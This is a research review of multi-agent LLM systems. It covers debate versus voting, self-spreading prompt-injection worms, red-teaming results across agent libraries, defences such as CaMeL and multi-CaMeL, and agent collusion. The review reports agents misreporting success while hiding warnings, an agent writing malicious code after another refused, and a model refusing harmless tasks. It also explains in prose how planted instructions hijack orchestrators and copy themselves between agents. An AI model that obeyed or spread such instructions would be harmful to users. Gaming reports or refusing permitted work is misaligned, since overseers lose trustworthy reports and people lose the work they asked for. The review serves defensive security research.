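The simplest alternative to a debate is for agents to answer separately and vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority answer before and after two rounds of discussion, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell after discussion in seven combinations, in the worst case from 40% to 28%. On school mathematics, it rose in six. Many of the changes were small enough to be noise, but on common-sense questions accuracy fell in all ten combinations.

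Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would be rewarded only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion. If pₜ is an agent's belief in the correct answer after round t, then under the paper's assumptions

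E[pₜ₊₁ | p₀, …, pₜ] = pₜ

so the belief may move in any one debate but on average stays where it was. A vote can still help. Three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, without exchanging a word.

The result depends on a symmetry in which each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses it alongside another theorem, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. The two theorems don't conflict because they make different assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that one way to break the symmetry is to give more weight to confident agents, provided that confidence is linked to being right. That link was weak among the agents of Pitre and colleagues, whose average confidence in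 the final round was 93 in correct debates and 89 in wrong ones.

The case for discussion is stronger when one agent knows something the others do not, but discussion also gives a lone mistaken agent a chance to persuade agents who would otherwise outvote it. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave a false passage to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared each debate with a vote among three independent answers, with the same number based on the false passage. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse.

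With two or three misinformed agents, debate instead beat the vote by up to 24 points, although Llama gained on fewer tasks than the other two models. True information also spread better than false information on one common-sense test. A single agent with a true passage gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while a single misinformed agent caused only 25% to 28% of the harm of misinforming all three. A one-sentence warning that the extra text might be unreliable, the easiest fix to apply in any of these studies, recovered up to 18 points under voting.

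Pitre and colleagues' data support debate more than their own account suggests. Debate turned a wrong initial majority into a correct final answer in 20.7% of cases and overturned a correct majority in only 3.6%. Ethics was the only one of the six subjects in which debate overturned more correct majorities than it corrected wrong ones. Some of the corrections may have been easy, because at least one agent gave no answer at some point in 46.3% of debates. Many of the agents could also consult evidence, unlike the agents in the study by Wynn and colleagues.

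Combining different models may also help, because they tend to make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's answers. If a pair could always settle on whichever model was right, it would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member. Debates that aimed at agreement lost most of this possible gain. The stronger model often gave up a correct judgement when debating a weaker one, and the pair performed close to the average of the two. Chen and colleagues got better results by asking the debaters to quote their evidence, point out weaknesses in their own claims and add what the other had missed, then having a judge decide. On average, this method beat the stronger model working alone, even when that model could use the same number of tokens on repeated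 attempts.

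## How malicious instructions spread from agent to agent

A malicious instruction can tell the agent that reads it to pass it on, whereas an honest error spreads only if other agents happen to accept it and build on it. To spread by itself, the instruction must get an agent to follow it and repeat it where another agent will read it, such as in a message or a shared file. If the agent follows the instruction but doesn't repeat it, the attack usually ends with that agent.

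OpenAI found instructions of this kind in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email that contained a hidden instruction to reply in Spanish and quote the whole email. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the hidden instruction to the next assistant in the exchange. This attack worked on GPT-5.4-mini, and a more elaborate one through the chat service Slack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw such attacks only in training environments and knows of no real incident.

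### An image that spreads through random chats

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave the first quantitative model of such spread. Its agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that accepts images as well as text. Each agent had an album of up to 10 images and a record of its last few chats. In every round, the program randomly split all the agents into pairs of one questioner and one answerer. The questioner planned a conversation, retrieved the image from its album that best fitted the plan, and sent it with a question. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album. Once an album was full, each new image replaced the oldest.

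The researchers altered an image slightly so that a questioner's search would nearly always retrieve it and both agents would then write a chosen harmful sentence. The search and the album copy the image, so it can spread without the model following an instruction to pass it on.

Let cₜ be the share of agents whose albums contain the image at the start of round t. The infection rate β is the probability that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it. The recovery rate γ is the probability that an agent loses the image in a given round, which happens mainly when newer images push it out. A chat can produce a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer does not, which has probability cₜ(1 − cₜ). There is one chat for every two agents, so

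cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) cₜ + ½ β cₜ (1 − cₜ)

Carriers do not always misbehave. If a carrier produces the harmful sentence with probability α, the infected share is αcₜ.

While carriers are rare, 1 − cₜ is close to 1, and each round multiplies their share by about 1 + β/2 − γ. The share therefore grows if β is greater than 2γ. Otherwise it shrinks to zero, though more slowly when the two are equal. The factor of 2 is there because only questioners can infect, and an agent is the questioner only half the time. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. If γ were raised to 0.4, the share would fall to zero.

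The attacker's best case is β = 1 and γ = 0. The number of carriers then grows by half each round on average at first, so one carrier becomes about 1.5ᵗ after t rounds. At that rate, the infection would reach a thousand agents in 17 rounds, a million in 34 and a billion in 51. Each thousandfold increase in the population adds only 17 rounds, so the time needed grows with log N. An attacker who compromised one agent per round would need a billion rounds to reach a billion agents. Growth slows once many chats pair two carriers, but by then the uninfected share roughly halves each round, so the final stretch also takes on the order of log N rounds. Gu and colleagues use a continuous version of the equation, in which the infection spreads slightly faster and going from a million agents to a billion adds 14 rounds.

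The million agents in the paper's title were simulated, and the researchers designed the simulation to pair them at random. To save computing time, they also placed the image in 1,024 albums at the start. Almost all the agents had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. If the image had started in one album, it would have needed about 17 more rounds to reach 1,024 carriers.

Smaller runs with 256 agents started with the malicious image in a single agent's album. By round 16, between 88% and 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once. Attacking one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them in 32 rounds. Shrinking the albums from 10 images to 2 slowed the spread but did not stop it. Agents discarded the image sooner, and the share producing the sentence in round 16 fell from 78–90% to 44–56%.

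### Text that passes along a chain

Gu and colleagues also tried written instructions, which infected none of their agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, had more success with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because these models were much better than LLaVA-1.5 at following complicated instructions.

The researchers' main test used a chain of agents. The first read an email, web page or PDF containing the attacker's text, and later agents summarised, edited or rewrote its output. The text contained instructions for each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its role and tools, and repeat the text for the next agent. For comparison, the researchers also used a version of the attack that did not copy itself.

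How much self-copying helped an attack depended on how much of the message history the agents could see. In one arrangement, agents shared the complete history, as in AutoGen's group chat, so later agents could read the malicious text even if no agent repeated it. In attacks meant to deliver scams, malicious links or false content, self-copying raised the success rate by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the other arrangement, agents saw only part of the history from the agents before them. Self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often than with full histories, while attacks without self-copying rarely got past two agents.

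Stealing data was harder because the attack had to compromise at least three particular agents: one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write code that would send the data out. With full histories and more than three agents, the version without self-copying did better at stealing data by 8.5% on average, because the self-copying version also had to repeat a long text and could make mistakes doing so.

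GPT-4o fell for the attacks more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari still call it more resistant, because it ignored 66% of the self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 Turbo only 9%. These percentages come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they most likely describe only the failed attacks. If so, attacks on GPT-4o that failed usually did so because the model ignored the instructions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo often tried to follow them but made mistakes. That supports the researchers' other conclusion, that a more capable model carries out an attack more reliably once it has accepted the instructions.

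Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, beginning with one infected agent. The instruction took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and 10.7 turns in a town of 50, so the growth in time was closer to logarithmic than proportional. For the instruction to keep spreading, agents had to retrieve it from memory, and they retrieved only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. The attackers' text included a line that made the scoring model rate it 10 out of 10 for importance. Without that line it scored 1.94, other memories displaced it, and the infection died out after three turns.

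### What the epidemic model assumes

The *Agent Smith* equation assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other, that all agents have the same infection and recovery rates, and that what they pass on never changes. Random pairing guarantees the first assumption. The other two are reasonable approximations for copies of one model that store an exact image, but none of the three holds in a software pipeline.

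MetaGPT's documents move from the product manager towards the engineer, and most roles do their work only once, so a compromised engineer has little opportunity to infect the product manager. The number of infected agents also can't keep multiplying each round, because a team of five soon runs out of new agents. If each agent passes an instruction on with probability 0.8, the instruction reaches the fifth agent, four handovers later, in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of runs. The last agent's ability to run code or send email matters more than how fast the infected share grows.

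In a chain where each agent sees only its predecessor's output, one agent that drops the instruction protects all the later ones, but in a randomly mixing population the other agents can still pass it to each other. If a share m of the agents is immune, the condition for the infection to die out becomes β(1 − m) ≤ 2γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, at least three quarters of the population would have to be immune.

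The third assumption, that agents repeat what they read unchanged, fails when agents write in their own words. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent ideologies through chains of up to 10 encounters. Before each encounter, the program wiped the agent's conversation and left it only its files. In some chains, agents kept passing a message on even as its ideology faded. A message about American dominance, for instance, ended up as a remark on the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. The versions that survived intact mostly told agents to copy the text word for word.

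Forecasts for whole populations depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts per agent. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured an 84% success rate against the model MiniMax-M2.5, and assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and that people clean up 5% of infections per cycle. Each infected agent would then initially infect 4.2 others per cycle, and infections would near their maximum within seven or eight cycles. By the paper's formulas, people would have to clean up 81% of infections per cycle to stop the outbreak, or 46% if each infected agent met only one other per cycle.

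### Newer models and slower outbreaks

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a setting with no messages between agents. Each simulated person had an assistant with a private memory, and the people exchanged ordinary files such as reports. An assistant that read a malicious file could store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into a new file, which another person's assistant would then read. Copies degrade when assistants paraphrase them, so the main attack also directed assistants to send new files through an outside service that restored the full text.

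The researchers tuned the attack separately for each of four models, then tested it on 36 new simulated workplaces and social settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. A hop is one infection in the sequence, starting with the assistant that read the original file.

| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Estimated chance of each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
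| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

The last column corrects for the fact that many chains were still active when the simulation ended.

All four models remained vulnerable, but infections spread differently than in *Agent Smith*. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, the number infected rose almost linearly, by about one every two time steps. Depending on the model, 69% to 100% of assistants adopted the goal when they read an infected file, but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. The flow of files between people therefore limited the spread more than the assistants' resistance did.

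Contacts were also very uneven. About 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after it infected the first. The *Agent Smith* equation does not account for such a file, which keeps an outbreak going even after every assistant's memory is wiped.

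Papadopoulos and colleagues found larger differences between models. In a team of six coding agents, they gave one agent an ideology and the task of spreading it by direct message. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other agent, the ideologies seldom spread beyond those two.

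The same group also spread instructions to perform an action, such as running an installation script from an unknown source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again resisted completely and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost completely, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 had rejected the ideology of AI dominance, so passing one test does not show that a model resists self-spreading instructions in general.

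Agents with a coding task often kept working on it and did not pass the instruction on, while idle agents without a defined identity were the easiest to infect. Where an agent stored the instruction made an even larger difference. An instruction saved in the file that was added to the agent's starting instructions at every session infected the next agent in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for one saved in another file. A library that lets agents edit their own starting instructions therefore makes self-spreading attacks easier.

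These tests provide little evidence about teams whose agents run on different models. Each simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model. Gu and colleagues gave half their agents LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, and almost all of each became infected, but they had optimised the image against both models. An attacker who doesn't know which models a team uses would have a harder time, and the differences that Papadopoulos and colleagues found suggest that one resistant model could block many routes of infection.

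*Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that other researchers had counted 506 posts with prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts at self-spreading messages there, but no evidence that any had been very successful. On their own copy of the network, unrelated posts diluted the message and agents trusted it less, and the team's usual method produced nothing that spread. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only when an ordinary malicious program overwrote the agent's instructions, so that the model no longer had to be persuaded.

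Attackers can also keep searching after early attempts fail. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna only after 4,002 trial runs. Its search on Grok 4.6 stopped after 571 runs, when about a fifth of the attacks were reaching a second assistant. Luna had looked similarly resistant at that stage, so the Grok result may reflect the smaller number of runs more than the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether new models are getting better at resisting these attacks.

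### Defences and what they cost

Lee and Tiwari tested whether agents are more cautious with a message when they know it came from another agent rather than the user. LLM tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, lowered the attack success rate by only 5% when used alone, since an agent can know where a message came from and still obey it. Marking, which inserts a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's, stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack.

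Combining defences worked much better. Tagging and marking together stopped all the attacks, and tagging with an order never to alter the user's instructions let through 3%. However, Lee and Tiwari wrote these attacks by hand, and the adapted attack on marking shows that a defence with a perfect score can soon fail when the attack changes. They did not measure whether the defences made the agents worse at their normal work.

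In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning in the agents' starting instructions did even better. It described self-spreading patterns of thought and made agents almost completely immune. The protection held even when the researchers searched for messages that could overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded an infected partner to remove the instruction from its files. In the epidemic model, the warning lowers the transmission rate β and raises the recovery rate γ for agents that meet a warned one. The warning is easy to add, though a team might work more slowly if its members became suspicious of legitimate requests.

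Other defences check what an agent stores. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. An assistant with this filter might discard some of the user's real preferences, such as a request to write all reports in a certain format. Limiting which outside services an assistant may contact would block the part of the attack that restores the full text, but the assistants could still pass on weaker copies.

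In *Cowpox* (2025), the defender releases a "cure" image that agents retrieve in preference to the malicious one, so the cure spreads through the same chats. The paper proves that, given enough rounds, this returns all infected agents to normal. According to *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), such cures make the agents' responses more alike and suppress the infection without really healing it. Agents that keep retrieving the same harmless image have less varied conversations, which is a drawback if several agents were used to get different views.

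A stricter approach prevents outside text from steering an agent's actions at all. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) reports that one such system, CaMeL, solved 77% of the tasks in a standard security benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

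## How the same attack fares in different libraries

Researchers who study self-spreading instructions have mostly built their own test systems, so their results are of little use for comparing the published libraries. Running one attack on several libraries tests more directly whether the conversation pattern determines the outcome. A researcher can attack the libraries as released, but then the roles, prompts, tools and turn-taking all differ at once. Or they can rebuild the same small team in each library, which keeps the pattern fixed, and compare the effects of whatever else each library adds, such as its default prompts.

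### ChatDev's weak points depend on the attack

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev as shipped, with GPT-4o behind every agent. The attacker was an outside language model that controlled none of the agents. It intercepted the messages sent to one agent, sent that agent its own instructions, and adjusted them after each exchange. Its goal was to make the finished program contain an extra function that lists the files in users' folders.

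MetaGPT had little resistance to the attack. On two sets of short Python problems, the function ended up in 75.7% to 99.2% of programs, depending on the role whose messages the attacker intercepted. On a third set, made up of larger development tasks, it ended up in every program. In ChatDev, the attack never worked when the attacker intercepted the messages of the chief executive or the chief product officer. It worked in 45% to 56% of cases with the chief technology officer's messages and in 60% to 69% with the programmer's.

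He and colleagues explain that MetaGPT is a simple chain in which nothing monitors or corrects the messages, while ChatDev sets the goal and output format of each phase in advance. ChatDev's two senior agents settle design questions in short decisions that have no room for a function. The narrow handover between phases, which can lose a rule about occupied squares, would then lose the attacker's function too. MetaGPT also sets its formats in advance, but its design documents list files and functions, so one more function fits in easily. The explanation is plausible, but He and colleagues reached it by reading ChatDev's code and did not test it by loosening the phase outputs and repeating the attack.

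Fifteen months earlier, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) had found nearly the reverse in *Evil Geniuses*. In their experiments, the user makes a harmful request, and the attacker rewrites one agent's role description so that the agent stops refusing. With GPT-3.5, ChatDev failed to refuse 80.6% of the requests when the attacker rewrote the chief product officer's description, 75.0% when it was the chief executive's, 6.9% when it was the programmer's, and none when it was the reviewer's.

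Both results can follow from the same sequence of phases. The design agents read a harmful request first, and if they refuse it, an altered programmer never works on it. When the request is harmless, no agent has a reason to refuse, and the attacker needs to reach an agent that handles the code. So the role that most needs protection depends on the attack, even within one library and one conversation pattern.

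Tian and colleagues also altered the description of the whole system in three libraries. GPT-3.5 on its own gave a fully harmful answer to 15% of their requests, compared with 29% for CAMEL, 32% for MetaGPT and 40% for ChatDev. They attribute the increase to the number of agents, which was two in CAMEL, five in MetaGPT and seven in ChatDev. But they tested each library with only one team size, so the roles or prompts could equally be responsible. The percentages imply 72 requests, so CAMEL and MetaGPT differ by two answers. The multi-agent systems also had up to 10 steps to produce a harmful answer, while the single model had 5.

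Tian and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4 is more informative about interaction. GPT-4 alone failed to refuse 56% of a standard set of harmful requests, while ChatDev running on GPT-4 failed to refuse 82%. They suspect that harmful content gets past the provider's filter more easily in programs and documents than in a plain answer.

### The same team in different libraries

He et al. also built small teams in both AutoGen and CAMEL, using four topologies: a chain, a tree in which pairs of agents report to a parent, a complete graph in which every agent talks to every other, and a graph with random connections. The attacker induced a specific behaviour or made the team refuse to answer.

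Averaged over all topologies, tasks and goals, the attack succeeded in 79% of cases in AutoGen and 82% in CAMEL. Success rates varied much more by topology, at 91% for the chain, 84% for the complete graph, 76% for the tree and 71% for random connections. The gap between topologies was widest when the attacker tried to alter the answers to multiple-choice questions, a change that other agents can easily notice. In AutoGen, this worked in 88% to 93% of cases in a chain and in 41% to 52% in the other topologies.

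Topology explains only part of the difference in results, because the teams also ranged from three to six agents and two of the topologies had a separate judge give the final answer. The position of the attacked agent mattered even more. In AutoGen's complete graph, the attack's success rate on biology questions was 43.9% when the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker and 95.3% when it intercepted messages to the third. Discussion seems to protect a team mainly when an honest agent still has a turn after the attacked one. The CAMEL figures on the same questions are less reliable, because two of the paper's tables swap the values for the tree and the complete graph.

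Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, built the same chain of agents in three libraries, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. In this chain, a compromised travel assistant recommends a malicious link, and an auditor agent rates the link's risk. The researchers disguised the link in 11 ways and ran each version 10 times, with and without three defences from earlier research on other attacks. The table averages their success rates over the 11 disguises.

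| Defence | CAMEL | AutoGen | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Defence A | 31% | 47% | 82% |
| Defence B | 69% | 83% | 98% |
| Defence C | 83% | 84% | 82% |

Without a defence, the attack was almost equally successful in all three libraries. Defences B and C made it more successful in all three, while defence A made it less successful in CAMEL, barely changed its success in AutoGen and made it much more successful in MetaGPT. Kong and colleagues do not explain this. The defences may have described what an attack looks like, leading the auditor to miss a disguised link because it did not fit the description.

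These figures rest on fewer independent observations than there were runs. In MetaGPT, 39 of the 44 combinations of disguise and defence had a success rate of exactly 0% or 100%, so the ten repetitions of each combination usually gave the same result. In a separate test, removing one word from the assistant's recommendation raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. With a model this sensitive to wording, small differences between the libraries' default prompts could account for much of the variation in the table.

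Changing the model or the interaction pattern had a larger effect than changing the library. In MetaGPT, with an expert reviewing the recommendation, the attack's average success rate was 94% on GPT-4o-mini, 51% on DeepSeek-Reasoner and 27% on Qwen-Plus. Replacing the review with a debate against an agent that offered a safe link lowered the GPT-4o-mini rate to 59%.

Studies disagree on whether AutoGen or CrewAI is more vulnerable to attack. Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, built a seven-agent university information system in both libraries and tried 13 attacks on each version with five models. The attacks succeeded in 31 of 65 tests in AutoGen and 45 of 65 in CrewAI. The two versions had the same roles and data but delegated work differently. In AutoGen, an agent hands the whole conversation to a specialist, while in CrewAI the orchestrator stays in charge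 and assigns subtasks. Nguyen and Husain argue that each handover in AutoGen gives a model another chance to refuse, and that specialists recognise an attack more easily when they see the full history.

Their data fit this account but do not test it. All five models resisted fewer attacks in CrewAI, which is some evidence of a real difference. However, the gap was one attack each for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four for Amazon's Nova Pro and six for Grok 2, so Nova Pro and Grok 2 account for 10 of the 14 extra successes. Nguyen and Husain also worded some attacks differently for each library. In two of Grok 2's CrewAI "successes", the model had invented the output.

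### When an agent can run code

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with near-default settings. In their attack, the user asks for the contents of a web page or file that an attacker has prepared. The agent that opens it passes on text written to look like a routine error report. The orchestrator treats the report as coming from its own team and tells another agent to run the attacker's code. In computer security, a program that uses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

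With GPT-4o and a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 58% to 73% of runs in AutoGen, 62% in CrewAI and 90% in MetaGPT. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it succeeded in 33% to 60% of runs in AutoGen and 2% in MetaGPT. When the malicious text was in a local file, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o fell to 8% in MetaGPT and rose to between 87% and 97% in AutoGen. MetaGPT was the most or the least vulnerable library depending on the model and where the text was. The tests used MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, which analyses data by running code in a notebook, rather than its simulated software company.

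The ranges for AutoGen cover three ways of choosing the next speaker: an orchestrator that keeps a record of progress, one that does not, and a fixed order. The paper's averages for the three on web pages range from 58% to 64%, while simple means of its per-model figures range from 67% to 77%. By either measure, the way the next speaker was chosen made little difference.

Triedman and colleagues compared the attack with two others on the same systems. When they asked directly for the malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out, GPT-4o-mini did so in 6% of runs, and the two Gemini models did so in about 40%. Older prompt injections worked in at most 1% of runs. Going through the orchestrator clearly gets past refusals that would stop a direct request. The study did not test a single agent that can both browse and run code. Such an agent might also act on the false report, which would mean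 the problem is the combination of tools rather than the conversation between agents.

Some traces do show the conversation itself failing. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the agent that reads files wrote some instead, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them, and the orchestrator ordered it to go ahead.

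### Where the rankings disagree

The table lists the success rates. A range covers different topologies or turn-taking rules in CAMEL and AutoGen, and different attacked roles in MetaGPT and ChatDev. A dash means the study did not test that combination.

| Attack | Date | Model | CAMEL | AutoGen | MetaGPT | ChatDev | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered system description, fully harmful answers (Tian and colleagues) | Nov 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 29% | – | 32% | 40% | – |
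| The same | Nov 2023 | GPT-4 | – | – | – | 39% | – |
| Message tampering, extra function in HumanEval programs (He and colleagues) | Feb 2025 | GPT-4o | 77–98% | 83–96% | 76–98% | 0–60% | – |
| Malicious code, web page (Triedman and colleagues) | Mar 2025 | GPT-4o | – | 58–73% | 90% | – | 62% |
| The same | Mar 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | – | 88–100% | 88% | – | 43% |
| The same | Mar 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 33–60% | 2% | – | – |
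| Malicious code, local file | Mar 2025 | GPT-4o | – | 87–97% | 8% | – | 68% |
| Deceptive links, no defence (Kong and colleagues) | Sep 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 51% | 51% | – | – |
| Deceptive links, average of three defences | Sep 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 71% | 87% | – | – |
| 13 attacks on a university system (Nguyen and Husain) | Dec 2025 | Five models | – | 48% | – | – | 69% |

No library is clearly the safest. ChatDev gave the most harmful answers in 2023 but resisted message tampering best in 2025. CrewAI did better than AutoGen against malicious files but worse in the university system. CAMEL has the lowest rate in two of the studies, but a few questions or a different prompt could erase its lead. All the models in the table are at least a generation old, so the absolute rates can't be applied to current systems.

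The evidence is strongest for the conversation pattern as a cause of these differences. ChatDev's zeros, the weakness of chains and the effect of speaking last are all consistent with how messages flow between agents. Where the pattern was the same, as in the tests with deceptive links, default prompts are the most likely explanation. Tool permissions limit the damage an attack can do. The code attack needs one agent that can run code and another that can ask it to, and CAMEL's original two agents had neither a browser nor an interpreter.

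Security researchers have argued that the choice of library hardly matters. According to Nguyen and Husain, the Unit 42 team at Palo Alto Networks built the same investment assistant in CrewAI and AutoGen, and traced most of the weaknesses to vague instructions, insecure tools and excessive permissions. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) supports that conclusion with newer models, but its evidence is weak because it compares a single restaurant receptionist in CrewAI with a team of stock advisers in AutoGen. With such different applications, similar weaknesses can't isolate the library's effect. The Unit 42 view fits the tests of deceptive links without a defence, where the results for three libraries were within five points of each other. It fits ChatDev less well, because a developer who chooses ChatDev gets its phases along with the code.

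None of these studies varied the pattern, the prompts and the permissions one at a time. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers a better basis for doing so. The benchmark tests teams of four agents against 300 attacks under three patterns (a central orchestrator, a fixed order and free handovers), using AutoGen and CrewAI and ten models. It also includes 100 harmless tasks, so a system cannot score well by refusing everything.

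### Separating data from instructions between agents

The code attack works because one agent's report about outside material becomes another agent's instruction. CaMeL, a defence unrelated to the CAMEL library, blocks this inside a single agent. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes in advance which tools the agent may call. A second model reads web pages and emails but has no access to tools, so the material it reads can fill in values in the program but not add steps.

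Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) that protecting every agent in this way does not protect the team. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, planned accordingly, and also emailed the data to an outsider. All three agents ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The researchers also prove that this gap exists in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source, if agents can pass on what their tools return.

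Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and sealed values that hold any tool output. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the program rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In a benchmark of 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The next table shows the share of 97 harmless tasks that the agents completed under each arrangement.

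| Model | Attack success without defence | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further drop in task completion from CaMeL to multi-CaMeL modest, which is fair for the strongest models, but the total drop compared with no defence is substantial. GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, completed less than a third as many tasks with the defence. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points, even though no attack in this benchmark had succeeded against it without the defence. Attackers who adapt their methods might do better. Fable 5's figures are low partly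 because it refused about half of the harmless tasks, perhaps recognising a security test. On the tasks it did not refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance work, multi-CaMeL lowered the average success rate from 79% to 55%. Most failures in both benchmarks occurred because the planning model must write its program before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when a result requires one.

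Multi-CaMeL also does not correct honest errors. A wrong ticket price would still reach the total as a sealed value. The researchers tested it only on hierarchies in which an orchestrator calls other agents like tools. AutoGen's group chat would be hard to protect this way because its manager reads the whole conversation, including any outside text that agents have quoted, before choosing which agent speaks next.

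## How collusion between agents is produced and measured

The instructions in the attacks above come from an outsider. In collusion, some of the agents themselves work against their system's goal, so a defence that checks where text came from offers little protection.

Researchers produce collusion in three ways. They can tell certain agents that they belong to a secret group and should advance its interests. They can reward collusion, as in pricing experiments where each agent has to maximise its own profit and all earn more if prices stay high. Or they can give agents an ordinary cooperative task and an opportunity to collude, such as a private channel, and see whether they do so unprompted. Telling agents to collude shows how much harm they can do when instructed, but little about how often ordinary teams would collude. Some researchers also study steganography, in which agents hide messages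 to each other inside innocent-looking text.

### A common goal to measure against

Private coordination is not always harmful. Suppose two agents in a software team privately agree who will take which ticket (a small unit of work). The agreement helps the team if it matches the tickets to their skills, but may hurt the team if a third agent is left with work it is bad at. The messages could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher needs a score for the whole team and an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agreement.

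The role-playing libraries are poorly suited to producing and measuring collusion. ChatDev's agents are supposed to write a good program, but no formula gives the best program they could have written or how much of the shortfall one pair of agents caused. Its agents also already talk in pairs, so a researcher cannot simply switch a private channel on and off. CAMEL's basic conversation has only two agents, so they have no other agent to collude against.

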